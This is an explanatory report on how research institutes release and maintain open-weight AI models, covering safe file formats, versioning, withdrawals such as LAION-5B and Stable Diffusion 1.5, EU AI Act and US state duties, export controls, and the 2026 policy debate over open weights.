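Weight files can carry malware. Many older ones use Python's pickle format, which can run commands on the computer that opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. An institute should use safetensors from the first upload rather than add it later, as contributors did for Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*.

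A safe weight file is less helpful if the model needs unfamiliar software. At launch, Apertus 1.5 ran only on the consortium's modified versions of Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models. Hugging Face's *Apertus 1.5 8B* describes a text-only copy, later made by somebody else, that works with the standard version of Transformers and needs no extra code from the download page. Users of the copy can't process images or sound, but they don't have to trust or maintain special software.

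Version names matter most to researchers who want to repeat an experiment. Ai2 stores intermediate checkpoints as named revisions of a single repository, and *OLMo 2 0425 1B* includes a short script that lists them all. The Apertus team does something similar but gives each post-training stage its own repository. Ai2's dated *Release notes* record what changed in each release and list OLMo 7B April 2024 with its former name, OLMo 1.7-7B. Without that record, a reader of an older paper might not know which file to download. Researchers should still cite the exact revision, because a developer can replace the files without changing the name.

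An institute has little control over how other people run its model. On 16 September 2026 the Apertus team sent the same simulated workload to its own servers and to five companies that hosted the 70-billion-parameter model. For replies of the same length, the average response time ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. The wait for the first piece of text ranged from 82 to 470 milliseconds. The team's own servers had the shortest response time, but they had an advantage because the requests came from the same computing centre. Among the companies alone, response times differed by a factor of two. This was a single test, so the ranking could easily change.

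Users may blame the institute when a company's servers run the model slowly. Differences in quality would be more serious, but nobody has measured them yet. Most of the team's benchmarks use the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, which several of the companies do not provide, and request limits slowed the other tests. An institute could make such problems easier to spot by publishing a few dozen prompts with the answers that a correctly installed model gives. It can also run its own service. CSCS (2026), the centre that helped train the model, announced one for its users that gives Swiss academics access to the model.

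### Corrected versions and old copies

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. For Olmo 3.1, it continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, improved two smaller research models, and added a 32-billion-parameter model for ordinary conversation, which users had asked for. Ai2 gave the new models a new version number, so researchers could still use the original Olmo 3 to repeat earlier work.

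Published scores may also need correcting. Ai2 reported that the longer training raised the reasoning model's ZebraLogic score by more than four points. Spiesberger and colleagues later found about half of that benchmark's puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data, which makes the gain hard to interpret. An institute should add this kind of correction everywhere it published the score, because few people who saw the original announcement will read the later paper.

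If a fault affects results but is otherwise harmless, keeping the faulty version online with a warning is usually better than deleting it. Ai2's preview versions of OLMo 2 used a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) that sometimes split text differently from the standard one. Ai2 kept these versions in a separate collection, *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models*, where it explained the fault and directed people to the later models. Researchers who had used a preview could then check whether the fault had affected their results.

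Many users never update. In December 2025, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo from July 2024 was still getting thousands of downloads on Ai2's page. Some of those users probably needed that exact version for research, while others may have left the old model's name in their software.

Adapted models are harder to correct. Oleg Lavrovsky, a member of the Apertus core team, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. If the consortium corrects a fault in the weights, the people who made derivatives have to repeat their training to include the fix. The consortium can email everyone who registered for the download, but it may not know who is using a derivative.

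Requests to delete personal data have the same problem. The use policy for Apertus 1.0, quoted in the forum discussion *Apertus*, promised a regularly updated file that users could apply as a filter to the model's output. The model card for version 1.5 offers no such filter. Swiss AI instead promises new weights at least twice a year and advises users to update every six months. This is easier for users than installing a filter, but someone whose data appears in the output may have to wait months for a correction. New weights may also retain the personal data, because version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0. Swiss AI will have to release versions faster to keep to this schedule, since ten months passed between 1.0 and 1.5.

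### Support after the grant ends

People may use a model for years after the grant that paid for it has ended. Someone still has to answer reports, correct the model card and keep the model working as other software changes. The institute should budget for part of an engineer's time and announce how long support will last. A model without support can stay online, as long as the institute states on the model's page that nobody is maintaining it.

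An institute can reduce the work of keeping a model running by getting its code accepted into the standard libraries, as the Apertus team was trying to do at launch. The libraries' maintainers can then help after the model's developers have moved to other jobs. This work is easy to put off after release, but it becomes much harder once the people who wrote the code have left.

Storage also needs long-term funding, especially for a release with many checkpoints. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face had roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes. That would hold around 1,600 checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, including the optimiser state needed to resume training. Hugging Face also removed its usual download speed limits for Ai2, which had more than 900 models and 1,200 datasets on the site. A smaller institute may not get these terms, which is another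 reason to keep the optimiser state for only a few checkpoints.

The institute should also keep a second copy of the weights elsewhere, perhaps on tape at its computing centre. Tape is slow to read, but a researcher who needs an old checkpoint can usually wait a few days. If the only copy is on a company's website, the institute could lose it when the company changes its terms or closes.

### Alpaca's public demonstration

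Some problems are serious enough that an institute wants to take something offline. In March 2023 the Stanford group behind Alpaca released a web demonstration that let anyone chat with its small, cheaply trained model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Alpaca* that they wanted visitors to find unexpected abilities and faults. They screened the conversations with OpenAI's content filter and added a hidden statistical pattern to the model's output so that others could sometimes recognise it as Alpaca's.

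The group already knew that Alpaca made things up and could write convincing misinformation. In the main test, the five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of an OpenAI model on everyday tasks such as writing emails, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 cases and OpenAI's in 89. The test was not designed to find problems such as made-up facts or misinformation.

The group shut the demonstration down on 21 March, about a week after it opened, because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters. It also said the demonstration had mostly achieved its purpose.

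This stopped Stanford from serving harmful answers to the public, but it didn't remove the capability. The code and training data stayed online. By early April, users had made more than 2,400 copies of the code repository, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had also published Alpaca-LoRA, a version that could run on a computer the size of a credit card and had its own live demonstration.

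Taori and colleagues had expected this. They wrote that people could get around the safeguards by training their own models, and that publishing the recipe had already revealed most of what someone would need. An institute can therefore open a public demonstration as an experiment and close it if it goes badly, but it can't take back code and data it has released. A week of closed testing would probably have been a better way to check whether the filters worked.

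### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, in 2022. It has more than 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image on the web. LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset itself contained no images.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. His paper *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and using classifiers to find further candidates. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that there were more than 3,000 suspected cases and that outside organisations had confirmed about a third of them.

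LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. LAION was right that an earlier warning would have let it act sooner. This is the practical reason for giving researchers a named contact, although they may not use it.

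The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out eight months later. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave LAION fingerprints of more than 16 million images and links, and Thiel provided others. LAION had calculated fingerprints for its own dataset in early 2023 to guard against people swapping the images behind the links, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspected image. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed.

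LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links no longer worked. But this limit covers only images that its partners already knew about. There could have been other abuse images that nobody had identified, so LAION went too far in saying that its figure "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands.

LAION also found a way to clean old copies of the dataset. It removed the 2,236 links together with tens of millions of other suspicious or explicit entries, because a published list of only those links would have given people a directory of illegal images. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete every entry missing from the new one, without learning which links led to abuse.

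Thiel's team also reported the addresses of the images to child-protection organisations so that they could have the images taken down at the source, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. When an image is removed from the web, its link stops working in every copy of the dataset, even those whose owners never heard about the withdrawal. But taking an image down doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, or models already trained on it.

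The best known of those models is Stable Diffusion, which grew out of research by Björn Ommer's group at LMU Munich. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) praised the model for distilling "the essence of billions of training images" into a few gigabytes. Robin Rombach of LMU and Patrick Esser of the company Runway led the work, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Runway later published version 1.5 from its own account, so the university could not have withdrawn that version.

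After LAION published the cleaned dataset, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the same week, in August 2024. Stanford had called the model the most popular one for generating explicit images. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

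Other users soon put an identical copy on the same website. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed 3.77 million downloads for the copy in April 2025, and the site still showed 2.36 million that November. The number could fall because Hugging Face counts only recent downloads. The decline is weak evidence that the withdrawal worked, because users may have moved to better image models.

### Withdrawing a model when copies remain

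If a model's training data has a serious fault, the reliable remedy is to train a new model on cleaned data, which may cost as much as training the first.

Withdrawal can still reduce use. Many people download whatever the original developer offers, and companies may stop hosting a model its developer calls unsafe. The institute can send hosting websites the checksums of the withdrawn files and ask them to block identical copies. Checksums would have identified the copied files of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not compressed or fine-tuned versions, because any change to a file changes its checksum.

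The institute should leave a page at the old address that explains the fault, lists the affected versions and links to a replacement. If it deletes the page without explanation, people who follow an old link will look for a copy elsewhere and may never learn why it withdrew the model. The institute should also write to registered users and the makers of known derivatives to tell them whether they can correct their versions or need to stop using them. They may only need a new file if the fault is in a settings file, but may have to start again from a different model if it is in the weights.

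## Meeting the law and taking part in policy

An institute's legal duties when it releases a model depend on whether the law treats it as the model's provider. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition includes public bodies, organisations outside the EU and developers who charge nothing, so a university in Zurich or a non-profit in Seattle can be a provider.

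The European Commission's *General FAQ* says offering a download is one way of placing a model on the market. But the EU AI Act also requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity, and nobody has settled what that means for free weights. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, draws on related EU rules to address this question. General guidance on product law says a non-profit can carry out commercial activities, depending on how regularly it supplies a product and with what intentions. A recital in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act says free software should not count as commercial if its maker doesn't monetise it.

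Ai2 releases models several times a year and helps people build on them, so it may or may not count as a provider. An institute in that position should probably assume it is one, because the duties for open models are fairly light.

In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Uploading the weights to Hugging Face doesn't make Hugging Face the provider. The partners should therefore name one of themselves as the provider before the release. Otherwise, a regulator may write to a university that thought another partner was responsible.

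### When research stops being exempt

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts most testing and development before a model reaches the market. A release candidate that an institute is testing internally is therefore outside the Act, but the same files may come under it once the institute offers them for general download.

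It is less clear how far the exemption covers published models. The guide says it applies when the main aim is to release a scientific artefact, including in academic and non-profit settings. That is a looser test than the Act's word "sole". But the guide also lists OLMo 2, from a non-profit research institute, as subject to some duties under the Act.

Pythia, which EleutherAI built to study training, would have a good claim to the research exemption. Apertus has a weak claim because Xu and colleagues describe it as "a foundation on which developers build products and services", and an institute can't invite companies to deploy a model while claiming that research is its only purpose. An exempt developer must still follow copyright and data-protection rules.

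### What the EU requires

A provider's duties depend on how it releases the model and whether the EU classes the model as a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
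| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, change and share it. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and must not charge for the model or otherwise monetise it. Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW probably meet the licence requirement, but a research-only licence does not. An institute that limits its model to non-commercial use as a precaution can therefore have more paperwork than one that chooses a permissive licence.

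The conditions can be awkward to meet. Apertus, for example, has an Apache licence but also a use policy and a registration form. The Commission's guidelines say that limits on use generally disqualify a licence, except for specific and proportionate limits that protect safety or fundamental rights. They also treat requiring personal data for access as a form of monetisation. The Act's recitals make an exception for data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, which might cover a list for sending corrections to users.

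The consortium has a reasonable case, but an institute that wants to be sure of the exemption should keep its use policy narrow and collect as little data as possible. It should certainly not use the contact list for fundraising.

A copyright policy must explain how the provider identifies and respects rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Apertus's developers went further than many by removing pages from sites that later blocked AI crawlers. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds a contact point for complaints and measures against copying protected text in answers. The consortium's work on memorisation is useful for those measures.

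In the Commission's template for the training summary, providers name their main datasets and, for text they collected from the web themselves, list the largest 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. This is a modest task for an institute that has already published its data but harder for one that has lost track of its sources, which is a good reason to keep the data inventory from the start.

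Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

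| Model | Approximate training FLOP | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 2.7B | 8.5 × 10^22 | Just below the lower threshold |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10^24 | Outside the rule of thumb, because it generates DNA |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 7.1 × 10^24 | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold |

The figures for Olmicro, Olmo and Apertus come from the six-operations formula and leave out post-training. The Apertus figure combines versions 1.0 and 1.5, because the guidelines count a provider's later training as part of the same model. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 trillion more tokens would take it past 10^25. The Act's recitals also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so the real margin may be smaller.

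The consortium would lose its open-source exemption if its model crossed the threshold. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that the model is much weaker than the most advanced ones and should not count as a systemic risk. That argument would be convincing for Apertus today. The consortium should still plan for the notification before starting a training run that long, because the duty to notify begins when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold.

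Evo 2's place in the table shows a weakness in these rules, because biosecurity specialists worry more about future genome models than about a chatbot that is less capable than the companies' best. The Commission could still classify a model outside the rule of thumb as general-purpose, but a genome model does only a narrow range of tasks.

Institutes that adapt another organisation's model rarely become providers of a new one. The Commission sets the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, and even above it, a provider's duties cover only the changes. Apertus 1.5 70B needed 13% as much computing as version 1.0, so an outside group could have made the same upgrade without taking on these duties.

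### What Apertus publishes, and from when the rules apply

Version 1.0 came with a public summary of its training content in the EU's format and a second document based on the Code of Practice. The consortium also provides its data inventory, code, recipes, charter and technical report. If the open-source exemption applies, only the training summary and the copyright policy are compulsory. The technical report covers much of what a regulator would ask a company for, including architecture, training data, computing and energy use.

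Publishing more than the law requires is sensible here. It protects the consortium if the Commission decides that the download form disqualifies the model, and companies that build on Apertus need much of the same information for their own compliance.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before Apertus 1.0 came out. Models on the market before the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

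The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change these dates. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it delays many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, bans further practices and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The delay mostly does not affect institutes that release only weights.

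An institute that also runs a public chatbot has separate duties as the provider of an AI system. It must tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark generated content so that software can recognise it. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the marking rule took effect on 2 December for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. These duties apply even if the institute publishes the model under an open licence.

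### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. All of these developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

An institute is unlikely to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations by accident. At the speed of Ai2's Olmo 3 run and October 2026 rental prices, that much computing would cost about $250 million. Training Apertus 1.5 70B has taken about a fourteenth as much computing.

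The compute test matters much more than the revenue test. Stanford, which hosts Marin, takes in billions of dollars a year, so a $500 million limit would not exclude it. SB 53 does not appear to exempt universities either. If training became cheap enough for a university to reach 10^26 operations, the university could face the same duties as a large company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue limit. It requires large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. An exemption with that wording would help Stanford but not Ai2 or EleutherAI, which do similar work but are not colleges.

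Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

California counts the compute used in a model's original training as well as in later changes. So if a university fine-tuned an open-weight model that a company had trained with more than 10^26 operations, someone could argue that the university had developed a frontier model. That reading seems unlikely to prevail, but a university planning such a release should ask a lawyer.

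### Export rules and published weights

US export controls cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher in the United States can count as an export. The rules generally exclude published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting files on a public website normally counts as publishing.

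The US government kept this principle when it first wrote controls for model weights. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the January 2025 rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight models. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open weights currently outweighed the risks. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

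An institute can lose the export-control exclusion for published material by restricting access to its weights. If it approves each applicant and forbids them to share the files, the weights are probably not published in the legal sense, and sending them abroad may require a check of the recipient and perhaps an export licence. A form that anyone can complete, followed by a licence that permits sharing, is much less likely to cause this problem. The access controls that protect best against misuse can therefore complicate export compliance the most.

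The rules matter most before weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that they were offline for more than two weeks.

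The government can use an order like that against a hosted model or weights an institute has not yet released, but the order would do little about weights that people around the world have already copied. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A new model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory would not yet be public, so it might need a licence if it used a listed technology. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

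### How institutes try to influence the rules

Institutes also try to shape laws before governments adopt them. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the government should treat powerful models with widely available weights. It received more than 300 comments. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including some who had developed the marginal-risk framework, urged the agency to compare open models with closed ones and with existing technology.

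The NTIA's report that July largely adopted this approach. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future, although supporters of openness often cite it as an endorsement. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against agreed thresholds and act if the risks grew. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the inquiry, which left the proposed monitoring without its original mandate.

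In the 2023 paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, EleutherAI and LAION joined GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and the think tank Open Future in asking lawmakers to define AI components clearly, state that sharing them in public repositories would not trigger the Act's requirements, and set proportionate duties for foundation models. The groups also wanted a workable research exemption that allowed limited tests in real-world conditions, and a role for the open-source community in governance.

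The final Act exempts open-source models from some duties, and a recital says that offering components through open repositories is not in itself monetisation. But its exclusion for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The paper's influence is hard to separate from that of others. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* says the company had represented open-source developers in the EU's deliberations since 2021 and sent its chief executive to Brussels. Mistral, a French company with its own open-weight models, also lobbied for lighter rules.

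**Public computing.** Stanford began a campaign for a national research cloud in 2020, and other American universities joined. A federal task force later proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costing $2.6 billion over six years. The government opened a smaller pilot in January 2024, whose contributors included Ai2, EleutherAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI.

LAION asked for much more in a 2023 petition, which proposed an international, publicly funded facility with about 100,000 AI chips. In August 2025 Nathan Lambert, then at Ai2, started a campaign for American laboratories with at least 10,000 chips each for open models. SB 53 also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, preferably based at the University of California. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the cluster depends on the state funding it.

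Campaigns for public computing have produced pilots and plans more often than computers on the scale requested. The argument for them is good, since many academic groups still cannot train even a billion-parameter model. Companies can support public computing too, because they sell the chips and cloud services.

**Government safety institutes.** Research institutes can give governments evidence as well as opinions. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested data filtering, and the Swiss consortium gave government specialists access to Apertus before its release. This kind of work probably influences officials more than a letter does. It can also give an academic team access to expertise that it could not safely or cheaply build itself. Both sides should agree beforehand which results the research institute may publish, especially if a test finds something dangerous.

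In its 24 July 2026 statement on who gets to understand AI, Ai2 said that the next phase of US policy would determine whether universities and non-profits could keep taking part in advanced AI development. It asked for continued access to open models, data and methods, and for practical ways for smaller institutions to build advanced systems.

The examples of outside research make Ai2's statement persuasive about the benefits of releasing weights. But it does not cover misuse, the main reason people give for restricting them, so it gives a policymaker who worries about biological weapons no reason to change their mind. Ai2 could have made a stronger case by explaining which tests a model should pass before release.

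### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Ai2 published its statement during a debate that was more about companies and China than about universities. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 that month, and American businesses were increasingly using cheap Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises a report by Axios that officials were considering cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchases and other pressure short of a ban. The Commerce Department had also examined adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

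Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then accused Chinese developers of taking the work of closed American models. According to *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI"; Huxiu, 2026), Bessent raised three measures: sanctions, the Entity List, and a requirement for American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models more generally.

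Companies responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and give researchers and start-ups more access to computing. It also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and says the law should deal separately with unlawful attempts to copy closed models.

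The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that closed models can also fail or leak and that defenders need strong models of their own. It also compares open weights with open-source software, where many people can find and fix faults.

Huxiu points out that the comparison with software is flawed because a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The letter's argument therefore depends on outsiders testing the model, which is useful but finds only the faults they think to look for. Huxiu also complains that the letter gives no boundary between legitimate distillation and theft. A fully open release would somewhat improve the comparison, since outsiders could also search the training data, but the letter's only request is for freedom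 to release weights.

Early reports disagreed about who had signed because the list was growing. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. A day later, Xinhua counted 32, including OpenAI, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* also reported that OpenAI had signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls OpenAI a later signer. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list on Microsoft's website included Google but not Anthropic.

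EleutherAI signed the letter, but Ai2 and the universities did not. Their absence doesn't show that they disagreed, since universities rarely sign industry letters quickly and Ai2 published its own statement the same day. Support was also slightly narrower than the number of signatories suggests. Huxiu noted that the first 25 included a lobbying group and two investors that had led its creation, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

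### Where matters stood in December

The White House took a lighter approach to American open-weight models than the signatories had feared. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, companies can let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt open models.

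Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the White House's AI review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, but might have to join later if their abilities improved greatly. The exemption is convenient for institutes but hard to justify on safety grounds. Because nobody can recall open weights, a review before release is the government's only chance to stop a dangerous model.

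Although open models were exempt, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies, as Stan (2026) reported on 20 August in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Congress was more supportive, and in September it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

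No general US ban on publishing weights appeared to be in force by early December. But on 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying lawmakers on the subject. An American institute could publish a model like Olmo 3 much as it could have a year earlier, but a project that depended on Chinese weights had more reason to worry about the rules changing.

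### The case for restricting the most capable weights

Advocates of restrictions mostly want them for a small number of very capable models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger of GovAI and colleagues accept that openness has benefited software and most AI research. But they argue that if a model can help cause severe harm, publishing it gives everyone that ability, lets them remove the safeguards and can't be undone.

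Seger and colleagues also dispute the analogy with software. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, the developers can fix it and users can install the update. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the weakness is in people's bodies and in public health systems, which nobody can fix quickly. Outside scrutiny may reveal the danger without making it easier to fix. They therefore suggest looking for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as access for vetted researchers, independent audits and staged release.

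In a January 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum, David Evan Harris, the Berkeley researcher who had questioned Runway about Stable Diffusion, called for a pause on new releases of what he calls unsecured AI until developers met certain safety requirements. He also proposed licensing the most powerful systems and holding developers liable for foreseeable misuse.

An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between a ban and an exemption. It calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This is more persuasive than the White House's exemption because it is based on the risks of a release. The article does not settle how a developer could show that the risk is acceptable once anyone can alter the model, and a small institute might struggle to pay for the tests.

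Opponents reply that a national restriction would not remove the models from the world. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. It adds that most universities and public-interest institutions can't build advanced models from scratch and have to build on open ones. The objection is strong when one country restricts models that others also publish. It is weaker for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because delaying that release could give defenders time even if another country caught up later.

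In the United States, a licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt court review. Similar deadlines would help institutes plan their releases.

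### Where institutes and companies agree

Institutes and companies both want to be free to publish weights and build on other people's. Both would benefit from clear rules on distillation, because institutes often train their models on text generated by stronger ones. Both also want governments to spend more on computing, although they might then compete for the same machines.

Research institutes and companies disagree most about what has to be open. A company can meet the July letter's definition while keeping its training data secret, even though scientists often need that data. A rule requiring developers to disclose more of it would put very little burden on Ai2 or the Apertus consortium, but it could expose a company to competition and copyright claims. If institutes campaign only for "open weights", they may secure a freedom they already have and miss the chance to ask for information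 they need.

The interests of research institutes and large AI companies can also differ over who carries the legal burden. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) explains that Mozilla supported duties for large AI laboratories partly to stop them from passing all responsibility to smaller developers. A university that fine-tunes a company's model is one of those smaller developers, so it benefits if the company has to document the model properly.

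Limits on the most capable weights would also affect institutes and companies differently. No institute's language model is near the frontier, so a high and well-designed threshold would not apply to Olmo or Apertus, while companies such as Moonshot or Meta could lose a product. Institutes would still lose access to strong models for experiments and for generating training data, but they could support such a threshold without giving up their own releases. Biology institutes would have more at stake, because some of their models lead the field.

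Institutes and companies also have different interests when it comes to a model's nationality. The July letter is about American leadership, and the bill in Congress warns people about Chinese models. Ai2 also uses the language of national leadership, and its largest known outside award comes from the US government and NVIDIA. But scientists need to use the best model for an experiment and compare results across borders. An institute that adopts the companies' arguments about China could find it harder to object when a government restricts foreign weights that the institute's researchers use.

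Before signing a joint letter, an institute should check whether the letter calls for research access and published training data, and whether it explains how developers should handle a dangerous model. If it doesn't, the institute can publish a separate statement, as Ai2 did, preferably one that also addresses the risks.
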